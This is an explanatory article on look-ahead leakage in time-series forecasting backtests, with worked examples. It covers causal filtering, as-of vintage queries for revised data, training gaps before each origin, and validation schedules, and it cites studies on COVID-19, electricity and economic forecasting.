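# Avoiding look-ahead leakage in time-series forecasting: causal filtering and forward-only imputation

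## What look-ahead leakage is and how it distorts a backtest

Time-series forecasting means predicting later values of a quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or next month's inflation, from a record that includes its earlier values. An analyst can test a forecasting method by waiting to see how accurate its forecasts are, or by running a backtest on past data. In a backtest, the analyst picks an earlier date, has the method forecast from there, compares the forecast with what then happened, and repeats this for many dates.

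Unlike a live forecaster, an analyst running a backtest already has the whole record, so values from after the simulated forecast date can influence the forecast. Look-ahead leakage is any influence on a forecast from information that was not available on its forecast date. It is one kind of leakage, which *Leakage in data mining* (2012), by Kaufman and colleagues, defines as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". In forecasting, whether information is legitimate depends mostly on when it became available.

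### The basic terms

Suppose a baker records how many loaves the shop sells each day and, when the shop closes at 5 pm on Monday, decides how many to bake for Tuesday. Monday at 5 pm is the forecast origin, which is when the baker makes the forecast. The horizon is the time between the origin and the moment the forecast is about, here one day. The information set is everything available to the baker at the origin, including sales through Monday and the fact that Tuesday is a public holiday. It also includes any forecast of Tuesday's weather that the radio has already broadcast, but not the actual weather on Tuesday.

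Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write a forecast as ŷ(t+h) = g(X(t), θ), where t is the origin, h the horizon, X(t) all the information available up to t, g the forecasting function and θ its parameters. They define the origin as the last known data point, which works if data arrive immediately. Data often arrive late, so it is safer to define the origin as the time when the forecast can actually be made. In one of their examples, a model that forecasts one day ahead uses summary statistics for the whole current day, so it can't run before midnight. People who work from nine to five would see the forecast only on the day it predicts, without the full day's notice that the backtest assumes.

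To score a backtest one needs a measure of error. Say the shop sold 100 loaves on Monday and 112, 98, 108 and 98 on the next four days, while the baker's method had forecast 102, 104, 104 and 106. The errors are 10, −6, 4 and −8. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of their squares, 54. On its own that number is hard to read, because some series are easy to forecast and others are not. Forecasters therefore speak of skill, which JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group on the subject, defines as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, generally an unskilled one. A common reference simply repeats the last known value. For the baker it gives errors of 12, −14, 10 and −10 and an MSE of 135. Measured skill is then

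measured skill = 1 − (MSE of the method) / (MSE of the reference) = 1 − 54/135 = 0.6.

A perfect forecast has skill 1, one only as good as the reference has skill 0, and a worse one has negative skill. The score means little unless the reference is a good forecast. In a random walk, each value is the last one plus an unpredictable step, so repeating the last value is the best forecast, and Hewamalage and colleagues point out that any apparent improvement on it is luck.

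### What a forecast may use, and how the future gets in

In an honest backtest, every number that enters a forecast must be computable from the information set at the forecast's origin. Formally, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call a forecast admissible only if it is measurable with respect to the information set. Roughly, "measurable" means that the contents of the set determine the forecast. For example, if two histories agree in everything available by Monday at 5 pm but differ from Tuesday on, the forecast for Tuesday must be the same in both.

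"Every number" covers more than the inputs, and this is where most of the trouble starts.

Inputs are still the obvious place to look for leakage. A dataset column may contain a value that nobody had at the forecast origin, either because it describes a later moment or because a statistical office revised it afterwards. The effect can be large. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tests a language model on forecasting questions about past events, giving it web pages that a search engine's date filter had passed as old enough, though some contained later information. The study uses the Brier score, which is the MSE of a probability forecast against an outcome coded 0 or 1, so answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with pages free of later information, the same as with no pages at all, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. Relative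 to a constant 50% forecast, measured skill rose from 0.04 to 0.57.

Leakage through fitted quantities is easier to overlook. A forecasting method relies on estimated numbers, such as the mean it subtracts from the series, the weights of a regression, or the coefficients of an imputation (a procedure for filling in missing values). If these are estimated from the whole record, every forecast depends on future data, even when its inputs all come from the past. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of an analyst who normalises or smooths an entire series before splitting it into training and test sets. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) identifies a published case in civil war prediction, where Muchlinski and colleagues had imputed their training and test data together. Pretrained models bring the same problem on a larger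 scale. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecast for January 2010 that takes only stock returns up to December 2009 as input, but comes from a model trained on data through 2015. The paper concludes that a credible backtest has to respect two cutoffs, one for each forecast's inputs and one for the model's training data.

An analyst can also introduce leakage by trying several methods on the test period and reporting the best. The test outcomes have then been used to pick the method, even if each method by itself obeys the rule. Suppose twenty methods produce random, independent predictions of whether sales will rise or fall on each of 100 days. Each method will be right on 50 days on average, but the best of the twenty will average about 59, and a report that shows only that method will look like a modest success. Choosing input variables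 by how well they do on the full dataset is the same mistake, and Kapoor and Narayanan list it as a separate type of leakage.

### Prediction, filtering and smoothing

Many methods don't work with the raw series. They first estimate something behind it. The baker might want to know the underlying demand for bread, of which each day's sales are only a noisy measurement. Statisticians call such an unobserved quantity a hidden state, and they classify estimates of it by the observations that each may use. Särkkä and Svensson (2023), in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*, define the three standard cases through probability distributions of the state given the measurements. In terms of dates they come to this:

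| Estimate | Time of the state | Observations used |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | later than t | up to t |
| Filtering | t | up to t |
| Smoothing | t | up to some T later than t |

A filtered estimate of Monday's demand is ready on Monday evening. A smoothed estimate may also use sales from Tuesday and the rest of the week. The smoothed estimate is normally better for studying the bakery's past demand because it uses more evidence, but it is not a valid input to a forecast made on Monday, even though it carries Monday's date. Closely related software produces both estimates (the Kalman filter, a standard recursive method, has a companion smoother), and the column name may be the only difference between them in a table of results.

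The term "smoothing" can be confusing here because in ordinary speech it means reducing the fluctuations in a series, for instance with a moving average. A moving average over the last seven days does that without using future data, so it isn't smoothing in the table's sense.

An operation is causal if its output at any time depends only on inputs up to that time. The term refers to time order, not cause and effect. A seven-day trailing average of umbrella sales, for example, is causal because it uses only current and past sales. A backtest that uses only causal operations can still leak if the analyst used the test period to choose their settings, such as by picking seven days because that length scored best there.

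### A centred average that forecasts noise

A small calculation shows how much false skill a seemingly harmless step can create. Let e(t) be white noise, here a series of independent random values with mean 0 and variance 1. Its past values don't help to forecast it, so the best forecast of e(t+1) without leakage is the mean, 0, which has an MSE of 1. Relative to that forecast, no method without leakage has a true skill above 0.

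Now suppose the analyst cleans the series with a three-point centred average before doing anything else, and stores the result as a feature dated t:

x(t) = (e(t−1) + e(t) + e(t+1)) / 3.

One third of the target is inside the feature. Using x(t) itself as the forecast of e(t+1) leaves the error

e(t+1) − x(t) = (2/3)e(t+1) − (1/3)e(t) − (1/3)e(t−1).

Because the values are independent, their variances add, and the MSE is 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3. The measured skill is therefore 1/3, on a series that nobody can forecast. A regression of e(t+1) on x(t) would give the same result, since their covariance and the variance of x(t) are both 1/3, which makes the best weight exactly 1.

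For a centred window of 2k+1 points, the same steps give an MSE of 1 − 1/(2k+1), so the false skill is 1/(2k+1). This is 1/7, or about 0.14, for a seven-day window and about 0.03 for a 31-day window. A trailing average, (e(t−2) + e(t−1) + e(t))/3, does not include e(t+1), so the regression gives it a weight of 0 and the measured skill is 0, as it should be.

The formula makes wide windows look nearly harmless, but that holds only while the averaged feature is the sole input. Most models also receive the raw history, and then simple subtraction recovers the future value:

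e(t+1) = 3x(t) − e(t) − e(t−1).

The MSE is 0 and measured skill is 1. A wider window does not prevent this if the model also sees earlier values of the feature. With the seven-day average, x(t−2) covers the days from t−5 to t+1, so e(t+1) equals 7x(t−2) minus the sum of the last six known values. Every input in that expression is dated at or before the origin, so a check that only compares dates would miss the leak.

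When the analyst uses such a model at a real forecast origin, e(t+1) does not exist yet, so x(t) is incomplete. Suppose the software averages the two available values in the three-point window, giving (e(t−1) + e(t))/2. The model with a backtest skill of 1/3 then forecasts this average. So does the model with a backtest skill of 1, because putting the shortened average into its formula gives 1.5(e(t−1) + e(t)) − e(t) − e(t−1) = (e(t−1) + e(t))/2. The MSE is 1 + 1/2, so the skill in use is −1/2. Both models do worse than forecasting 0 every day, even though both had positive skill in the backtest.

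Unlike white noise, real series are partly predictable, so leakage mixes false skill with true skill and the total may look plausible. Leakage can also lower the score. In *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026), a study of the data behind British electricity auctions, the effect of wrongly timed inputs on apparent accuracy ranged from negative to strongly positive. Chen and colleagues found that stock-market models trained on later data mostly forecast earlier returns less accurately than models trained only on data from before the origin, perhaps because relationships learned from a later period fit an earlier one badly. They still count such forecasts as violations of the information set. That seems right, because a backtest is supposed to estimate how a method would have done in use, and leakage that lowers the score also makes this estimate wrong. A disappointing result is therefore not evidence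 that the pipeline is free of leakage.

### How common leakage is in published research

The best-known count of papers with leakage comes from Kapoor and Narayanan, who collected 22 reviews in which researchers had checked machine-learning papers in their own field for errors. The reviews found leakage in all 17 fields they covered, from medicine to software engineering, and in 294 papers overall. (The preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gives 329, so readers may see either figure.) Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. Nobody drew a random sample of machine-learning papers, so we can't use the count to estimate what share of the literature has leakage.

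For one topic they also reran the analyses. Of twelve papers on predicting civil war that shared complete code and data, four contained errors, and these were exactly the four that had reported complex machine-learning models beating logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. With the errors corrected, the advantage vanished in three. In the fourth it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks cases that ended in war above cases that did not. Leakage had produced the main finding in all four papers, but only some of it involved time. One paper, for example, had used variables that were proxies for the outcome.

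The count had grown by May 2024, when the project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 41 papers from 30 fields, which together identified 648 affected papers. Both totals cover all kinds of leakage, including duplicate records, several samples from the same patient, and the absence of a test set. Only four of the 41 entries name temporal leakage, and two of those also name other faults. Other entries may also involve look-ahead leakage, because "pre-processing on train and test sets together", a much more frequent entry, also lets in future information when the data are in time order. The two entries that name only temporal leakage give some idea of how often reviewers found it when they looked for it. Tu and colleagues found it in 11 of 58 software-engineering papers in 2018, and Lyu and colleagues found it in 3 of 9 papers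 on IT operations in 2021.

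## Recovering the data as they stood on each forecast date

Most datasets hold one number for each date, usually the latest version. That number may have arrived well after the date it describes and may have been corrected since. Cutting the dataset off at the forecast origin removes the later dates but keeps later corrections to the remaining ones. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, give US economic growth in the first quarter of 2022 as an example. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first put it at −1.4%, a month later at −1.5%, and in its third estimate at −1.6%. A forecaster working between the first two releases had the −1.4% figure, even if a database shows a different one today.

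### Two dates for every value

An analyst needs to know both the time each value describes and the date it was issued to rebuild the data a forecaster had. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes COVIDcast, a public database from the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University that records both. When a source revises a figure, the database keeps the old row and adds a new one with the same "time value" (the time described) and a later issue date. It therefore contains every vintage of the data since tracking began, where a vintage is the dataset as it stood on a given date.

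The baker's sales can show how to get a vintage out of such a record. Suppose a bookkeeper enters the sales, counts an order of eight loaves twice on Tuesday, and is away on Wednesday:

| Day of sale | Issued | Loaves |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Monday, 5 pm | 100 |
| Tuesday | Tuesday, 5 pm | 120 |
| Wednesday | Thursday, 9 am | 98 |
| Tuesday | Thursday, noon | 112 |
| Thursday | Thursday, 5 pm | 108 |

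An as-of query for the forecast that the baker makes on Wednesday goes like this:

1. Fix the origin as a date and a clock time, here Wednesday at 5 pm.
2. Discard every row issued after that. Only the first two rows remain.
3. For each day of sale, keep the remaining row with the latest issue time. This gives 100 for Monday and 120 for Tuesday.
4. Leave a day with no row empty. Wednesday's sales have happened, but nobody has entered them yet.
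5. Compute the inputs and fit the model on this snapshot alone, then move to the next origin and run the query again.

At the Thursday origin, step 2 keeps all five rows, and step 3 selects 112 rather than 120 for Tuesday. Agyekum and Obese write the same rule as an operator that returns, for time t as of τ, the version with the latest issue date on or before τ. If the record has issue dates but no clock times, it is safer to treat a value as available only from the day after its issue date.

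On the finished record, the forecast that repeats the last value had an MSE of 135. With the as-of data, Tuesday's forecast for Wednesday is 120 and misses by −22 instead of −14. Wednesday's forecast for Thursday is again 120, because nothing newer has arrived, and misses by −12 instead of 10. The MSE is then (144 + 484 + 144 + 100)/4 = 218. If an analyst ran this rule on the finished record and compared its forecasts with those the baker had made, the analyst would measure a skill of 1 − 135/218 = 0.38, even though both sets of forecasts came from the same rule.

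COVIDcast returns the most recent issue by default, so the user has to request an earlier one. Both values in a growth rate must come from the same snapshot. For example, if a statistical office rescales a price index so that last year's 250 becomes 100, and this year's first release is 104, dividing 104 by the old 250 makes a 4% rise in prices look like a 58% fall.

Forecasters also have to choose which version of the data to use for the training rows. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) fitted each model on the data available on its forecast date. In such a snapshot, the older rows have had time to be corrected but the newest haven't, so the model is trained on cleaner inputs than it will receive when forecasting. Reinhart and colleagues recommend training on the initial versions instead, taking each row's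 inputs as they stood on that row's own date. Both approaches use only data available on the forecast date, but the second trains the model on the kind of data it will use to forecast.

Forecasts are scored after the event, so the outcome can come from any later vintage, but it has to be the same vintage for every method. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), for example, describes how European grid operators publish the electricity load they measured and then, up to three months later, a version settled after re-metering. In a synthetic demonstration in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026), leaking later revisions into past inputs raised or lowered the errors, depending on which version was the target. If the target is the first published figure, it includes reporting error, and revised inputs may no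 longer contain any trace of that error.

Outcomes used for training get no such freedom. They must come from the snapshot, like everything else the model sees before the origin.

### Publication delay, backfill and restated accounts

*Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) defines the lag of a report as its report date minus the date it describes. The shortest lag at which a source publishes anything is its publication delay. Later revisions vary a lot, even within one subject. Among the series McDonald and colleagues used, those from medical insurance claims arrived after three to five days and then changed for weeks as late claims came in, which is known as backfill. A survey series arrived after two days and hardly changed. Reported COVID-19 cases arrived after one day, but their revisions were erratic. Around Charlotte,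 North Carolina, a spike in cases stayed in the data until a major correction on 19 October 2020 lowered it and changed the earlier values too.

Backfill usually pushes counts up, but Tang and colleagues point out that it can move a percentage either way because the numerator and denominator fill in at different speeds. Backfill can also take much longer for some data than for others. In Massachusetts, more than 90% of confirmed cases for a given day were in the data within a week, whereas COVID-19 insurance claims in the north-eastern states mostly needed about 60 days to reach that level.

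The number of revisions is a poor guide to their size. In the US series that Agyekum and Obese examined, statisticians revised each consumer-price figure five times on average, but the revisions to annual inflation had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. As one would expect from such small revisions, Agyekum and Obese found little difference in accuracy between inflation forecasts from real-time and revised data. An analyst can't assume the same of another series without checking its revisions.

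Company accounts are often published after a delay and later revised. Suppose a firm's financial year ends on 31 December, it publishes its profit in late February, and a year later it restates the figure after finding an error. If a database files the restated profit under 31 December, a backtest that forecasts from the following January can use a number that the firm did not have at the time. A forecast made that January should use the profit from the last accounts published by then, and one made that March should use the original figure, even though it contains the error.

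Delay matters most for a series that is used because it moves early. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three senses in which one series can lead another in *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*. An association lead is a match between the two series in hindsight. A predictive lead improves forecasts on data not used to fit the model. An operational lead still improves forecasts after allowing for delays and other real-time conditions. An indicator that runs two weeks ahead of hospital admissions but takes one week to arrive has an operational lead of one week at most. Mellor and colleagues recommend that researchers report the delays and the extent of revisions, and use real-time versions of the data where they exist.

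### Tomorrow's temperature

Some covariates, or additional inputs, describe the period being forecast. Electricity demand depends on the weather, for example, so a forecast of tomorrow's demand needs tomorrow's temperature. On the forecast date, only a forecast of that temperature is available, so *LightGTS-Cov* (2026) gives its model weather forecasts instead of the later measurements.

Many published tests use the measured temperature anyway. *$t_0$* (2026) reruns an electricity benchmark from the user guide of skforecast, a Python library, in which each model receives the actual temperature of the day it forecasts. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses reanalysis data, a later reconstruction of the weather, as "perfect forecasts". It acknowledges that these data would not exist at prediction time and calls the practice common where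 nobody has archived the real forecasts.

A simple case shows how much a backtest understates the error when it uses measured temperatures instead of forecast ones. Suppose demand changes by b megawatts per degree, the weather forecast has an error with standard deviation s that is unrelated to the forecast itself, and everything else the model misses has standard deviation σ. The MSE is σ² with the measured temperature and σ² + b²s² with the forecast temperature. If b = 50, s = 1.5 and σ = 100, these are 10,000 and 15,625, so the typical error is 100 megawatts in the backtest and 125 in actual use. Relative to the MSE with the forecast temperature, the false skill is 0.36. Weather forecasts get worse further ahead, and with s = 3 the false skill is 0.69.

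Using the actual weather would probably distort a backtest of wind or solar forecasts more than a backtest of demand forecasts. *EnergyBench* (2026) is a live benchmark for European power markets that fixes its covariates before the market deadline. In this benchmark, covariates reduced the error of Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model, by 51–66% on wind and solar output but by at most 10% on demand.

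Recovering the weather forecasts available on a given date requires treating each one as a value with its own issue time. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026), a district heating study that uses weather data for Munich, takes all 24 hourly temperatures for a day from a single weather model run started at 12:00 UTC before that day. It compares the results with those from measured temperatures on the same 208 days. A series built from the first hours of successive runs would include forecasts issued during the day being predicted, and using a single run avoids this leakage. A run's forecasts are issued after its start time because they take time to compute and distribute.

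Even this reconstruction is approximate. The archive contains hindcasts, which are forecasts a weather centre computes afterwards for past dates, so they may differ from what forecasters received at the time. Forecasts issued at the time can also come too late to use. *EnergyBench* notes, for example, that the French grid operator publishes its final forecast after the market deadline.

If no archive of past forecasts exists, an analyst can run the backtest once with the measured values and once with noise added to them. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) tests models both with exact future covariates and with noisy forecasts of them. The noise has to be about as large as real forecast errors at the forecast horizon. It also has to be correlated from hour to hour, as weather forecast errors are, because a model could too easily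 average away independent noise.

### How much finalized data flatter a forecast

McDonald and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of vintage and finalized data in this literature. They forecast COVID-19 cases in 306 US hospital referral regions (groups of counties served by the same hospitals), using every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020 as a forecast date. The target was the seven-day average of new cases per 100,000 people, 7 to 21 days ahead. Their basic model was autoregressive, meaning it forecast the case rate from its own past, using the current rate and the rates 7 and 14 days earlier. They refitted it on each forecast date to the latest 21 days of data from all regions.

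Five other models each added one indicator, at the same three lags. Three came from insurance claims for doctor visits, one from a survey that asked people whether they knew anyone nearby who was sick, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste. McDonald and colleagues scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), which penalises wide prediction intervals and outcomes that fall outside them, so lower scores are better. They also had the models predict hotspots, regions where cases would grow by at least 25% in a week.

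On vintage data, four of the five indicators modestly improved the case forecasts. The best models had a WIS about 20% below that of a flat-line forecast at the shortest horizons and about 10% below it at the longest. Repeating the analysis with finalized data made accuracy look up to 10% better. *Supplementary Information for Can Auxiliary Indicators Improve COVID-19 Forecasting and Hotspot Prediction?* shows that, for forecasts seven days ahead, every model's WIS was at least 8% higher on vintage data than on finalized data. The gap shrank at longer horizons because longer forecasts rely less on the newest values. (Leaked weather data, by contrast, do more damage at long horizons.) Finalized data made even the basic model look better than it was, because the case counts themselves had been revised.

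The ranking of the indicators also changed, which is arguably worse. Two of the claims indicators measured the share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms, using data from different companies. With finalized data, they performed almost equally well and both clearly beat the basic model. With vintage data, one kept its advantage, but the other was no better than the basic model because its recent values changed much more after publication. A health agency choosing between them on finalized data could easily have picked the one that did not improve its case forecasts.

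The Google indicator was the only one that improved forecasts on average while cases were rising, which is when forecasts matter most. But McDonald and colleagues used its final values with no delay, even though the data arrived at least a week late through 2020. They reasoned that the delay was avoidable and that there was no reason for the values to change later. The result therefore shows how a faster feed could have improved forecasts, but nobody could have achieved that improvement in 2020.

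In that comparison all the models at least received the same kind of data. The bias can be larger when only one side has the corrections, as in the bakery example. Aygün and colleagues reported in *Nature* that ERA, an AI system that writes forecasting software, had beaten the ensemble of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) by 11% in WIS on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024/25 season. The ensemble's forecasts were real ones, made each week from preliminary data. ERA's were retrospective and used consolidated data. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the last available data point later changed:

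| Later change in the last data point | ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| more than 25% | 0.69 |

Where the data hardly changed, ERA had no advantage over the ensemble. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage produced essentially the whole gain, and they advise testing new methods prospectively where possible. The leakage does not make ERA a bad forecasting system, since a substantially revised version came first for all three diseases in the following season's real-time contests. Anyone who has the first and final versions of a series can repeat the comparison in Bracher and Funk's table as a simple check for leakage, because a real advantage should not vanish where revisions are small.

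### When finalized data are the right choice

Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, deliberately used finalized data to test whether case counts help forecast hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts. This idealized setup assumes that final figures are available at once. All their models used the data as they stood on 26 July 2022, including one to three recent days that a forecaster would not yet have had. They found that adding case counts did not consistently improve the forecasts, and argue that if cases don't help even with finalized data, using them in real time would be harder still.

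This reasoning is sound if using finalized data favours the option that loses. That is only partly true here, because the model without cases also received finalized hospital data. The argument therefore holds only if revisions affect the case counts more than the admissions. That is plausible for cases dated by the day of the test, because counts for the latest days are typically incomplete. It is less certain for cases dated by the day of the report. If cases had improved the forecasts, a second run on vintages would have been necessary before anyone could recommend them as an input.

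Finalized data are also fine for questions about the past, such as whether admissions tended to follow infections. They become a problem when someone presents a model's accuracy on them as what a forecaster would have achieved at the time.

### Forecasting the revisions

When early figures are unreliable but past revisions followed a pattern, a forecaster can estimate the final values from the first reports. These estimates are legitimate inputs because they use only data available on the forecast date. Tang and colleagues built a system called Delphi-RF to produce them.

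A value may take half a year or more to settle, so the analyst first chooses a target lag by which most revisions have happened, such as 60 days for insurance claims. The system then trains only on dates at least that old, because their target versions have already arrived. Its inputs include the recent level of the series, the day of the week, and the size of the latest revisions to nearby dates. It predicts quantiles for the value at the target lag. In a backtest, the analyst has to choose the target lag using only revisions that had happened by the forecast date.

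The gains were largest for the newest data. On the day of first release, the share of insurance claims related to COVID-19 differed by roughly 57% from its value 60 days later, and Delphi-RF reduced this error to 15–17%. For the share of positive antigen tests, the error fell from about 14% to 6–7%. Because the system has to wait for its training targets, it was still using patterns from weeks before when reporting changed abruptly during the Omicron wave in the winter of 2021–22, and its accuracy dropped. It is simpler to leave out the newest days until they are complete, but as Mellor and colleagues note, that adds delay.

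### When nobody kept the vintages

Reinhart and colleagues found that many outside sources keep no public or convenient record of their revisions. When old versions are unavailable, the analyst can impose a delay on each series. With a delay of d days, a forecast made at τ may use only values for dates up to τ − d. The delay should be based on the source's publication schedule and be closer to the longest recorded wait than to the average. Mellor and colleagues cite a study of hospital admissions in Colorado that removed the latest four days of wastewater data to allow for processing time.

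Adding a delay to the backtest corrects when each value becomes available, but the values still include later revisions. After four days the forecaster in Colorado would have had a first version, while the backtest supplies the final one. Extending the delay until revisions have normally ended removes most of this leak, but the backtest then tests a forecaster who ignores recent data. Running the backtest with several delays shows how much the result depends on the delay chosen.

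An archive is easy to start. A scheduled job can download each series every day, store the file with the time of download, and never overwrite an old one. Every value in the first download gets that day's issue date, because nobody knows when it was published or last revised, so as-of queries for earlier forecast dates will correctly return nothing. After a few months, the analyst can use the archive to see how large revisions tend to be and judge whether they could account for the forecast skill measured on the older data.

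Until then, a backtest report should list the series without vintages and the delays imposed on them. It shouldn't call the measured skill an upper bound, because revised inputs can also make forecasts worse.

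## Setting the training cutoff and the test periods

An as-of query recovers the data for a single forecast date. A backtest needs many forecast dates, and for each one the analyst must also decide which past examples the model may learn from. A training example pairs the inputs from a past day with the outcome the model should have forecast. For a forecast seven days ahead, the example made on day 50 has day 57's sales as its outcome. An example made before the forecast date can therefore still contain a value from after it.

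### Moving the origin through the record

The quickest backtest has one origin: the analyst fits a model on everything before it and forecasts everything after it. Hewamalage and colleagues object that this gives only one forecast per horizon for each series, and that its error may reflect something peculiar to those weeks, such as Christmas sales. Rolling-origin evaluation moves the origin forward through the record instead:

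1. Choose the horizon, the first and last origins and the spacing between them, and use the same origins for every method.
2. At the current origin, recover the data as they stood.
3. Keep only the training examples whose outcomes had arrived by then.
4. Fit the model on those examples, along with anything else that needs estimating, such as a mean used for scaling.
5. Make the forecast and store it unchanged.
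6. Move to the next origin and return to step 2. Score each stored forecast once its outcome is in.

*Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* follows much the same routine and adds that the analyst should report any origins left out and any missing outcomes.

The training period can be an expanding window, which starts on a fixed date and grows with each origin, or a sliding window, which keeps a constant length by dropping its oldest examples. Neither causes leakage. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend expanding windows for short series, and think sliding windows may help machine-learning models that take only the last few values as input and so can't distinguish old examples from new ones.

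The analyst doesn't have to refit the model at every forecast origin. Software for classical models such as exponential smoothing and ARIMA usually does, while users of machine-learning models mostly keep the fitted parameters for a while and only feed in new observations. The backtest should follow the refitting schedule that will be used in practice. For example, a model fitted on day 100 may forecast on day 120 from inputs up to day 120. Its parameters are then 20 days old, which may reduce accuracy but doesn't cause look-ahead leakage.

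Setting the first training cutoff earlier allows more test forecasts but leaves less data to train the first model. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) proves that every forward-only scheme faces this trade-off, because the smallest training set and the test periods together cannot exceed the whole record. With 1,000 days of data and a model that needs at least 600 of them for training, at most 400 can be test days.

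### The gap before each origin

Step 3 needs an exact rule. Suppose a training example was made on day s with horizon h, and the source publishes each value d days after the day it describes. The outcome belongs to day s + h and arrives on day s + h + d. At origin T the model can learn from the example only if

s + h + d ≤ T, or equivalently s ≤ T − h − d.

With T = day 100, h = 7 and d = 1, the last usable example is from day 92. Its outcome is day 99's sales, which arrive on day 100. The next example's outcome is day 100's sales, which arrive on day 101, a day too late. So the analyst has to drop the seven examples from days 93 to 99, even though all their inputs are available. In general, the gap removes h + d − 1 examples.

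Li states the same rule without the delay. *4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026) describes a free forecasting application that lets the user remove h − 1 rows before the test period, which is the gap for d = 0. The application doesn't do this automatically, so anyone who forecasts more than one step ahead has to remember to set it. If the analyst wants to train on settled outcomes, d must also include the time they take to settle, such as the 60 days for insurance claims.

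Training inputs should have the same delay as live ones. On day 100 the newest sales figure is day 99's, so the training example with its origin on day 92 should use sales only through day 91. Including day 92's figure would not leak future data into a forecast made on day 100, but, like training on revised figures, it would give the model better inputs than it will have in use.

A missing gap does the most harm when outcomes overlap. Suppose the baker's daily sales vary independently around a known mean with variance 1, there is no delay, and the target is total sales over the next seven days. The best possible forecast is the mean, which has an MSE of 7. Suppose the training set wrongly includes the example made on the day before the origin. Its outcome covers days T to T + 6, and the target covers days T + 1 to T + 7, so they share six days. Using that outcome as the forecast leaves only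 the difference between two single days as the error, with an MSE of 2. The measured skill is then 1 − 2/7 = 0.71, even though no legitimate forecast can beat the mean. With the gap in place, the newest usable outcome ends on day T and shares no days with the target, so it doesn't help predict the target.

If the analyst refits every 30 days and leaves out the gap, this overlap affects only the first six origins after each refit, so the false skill is smaller and harder to notice.

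### Choosing the settings on earlier data

Most methods have settings that somebody must choose, such as the number of past values to use, the length of a sliding window, or the method itself. The analyst can choose them by running a rolling-origin evaluation over a validation period that comes before the test period. The gap rule applies there too. If the horizon is seven days, the delay is one day and testing starts on day 601, the schedule could look like this:

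| Stage | Forecast origins | Last training example at the first origin |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | days 401 to 593 | day 393 |
| Test | days 601 to 720 | day 593 |

Validation stops at day 593 because the outcome of that day's forecast arrives on day 601. The analyst then freezes the settings and refits the model on all examples up to day 593, including those from the validation period.

Comparing methods on the test period instead can make a lucky method look skilled, as with the twenty random predictors earlier. Gogas measured how often this happens with ten forecasting models on 200 simulated random walks. In 32% of the data sets, the best of the ten forecast a 60-month test period more accurately than repeating the last value did. When Gogas selected the model on earlier data, it still beat that baseline in 21–25% of the data sets, but by luck rather than leakage. Also requiring the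 improvement to be statistically significant reduced the false successes to 0–1%, but missed almost two thirds of the cases that had a strong signal.

In a real example from the same paper, Gogas forecast US unemployment twelve months ahead, with test origins from April 2010. Gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, had a skill of 0.35 relative to repeating the last value. Linear regression had done best on the data before 2010, but its skill over the test period was −0.35. Presenting gradient boosting as the main result would imply that a forecaster in 2010 would have chosen it, when only later data suggested that choice. Gradient boosting may well be the better method at this horizon, but showing this would take new data, since a test that allows for the search over ten models gave a p-value of 0.12.

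Choosing input variables and deciding when to stop training a neural network are also forms of tuning. Another of Gogas's tests used 80 rows of data with 120 predictors of pure noise. Selecting predictors once on all the training rows, before dividing those rows for validation, gave an AUC of 0.77. Repeating the selection within each division gave 0.42, where guessing gives 0.5. Li adds that searching over settings amplifies any leak in the validation data, because the search favours the setting that benefits most from the leak.

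### Random splits

K-fold cross-validation is the standard way to test a model on data without a time order. The analyst shuffles the examples and divides them into k parts called folds, then, for each fold, trains a model on the other folds and tests it on that one. In a time series, this puts most test examples between training examples from just before and just after them. Leaving out observations one at a time has the same fault, except in a few cases, according to the documentation of Stan, a statistical modelling language.

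Li simulated 3,000 independent daily returns, which nobody can forecast. The target was the total of the next 20 returns, and the inputs were four moving averages of past returns. For each forecast, the model found the training example with the most similar inputs and copied its outcome. Since the averages change slowly, that example usually comes from a neighbouring day, and its outcome shares most of its 20 days with the target. Shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave a correlation of 0.32 between forecasts and outcomes, which corresponds to a measured skill of about 0.10 when the forecasts are optimally rescaled.

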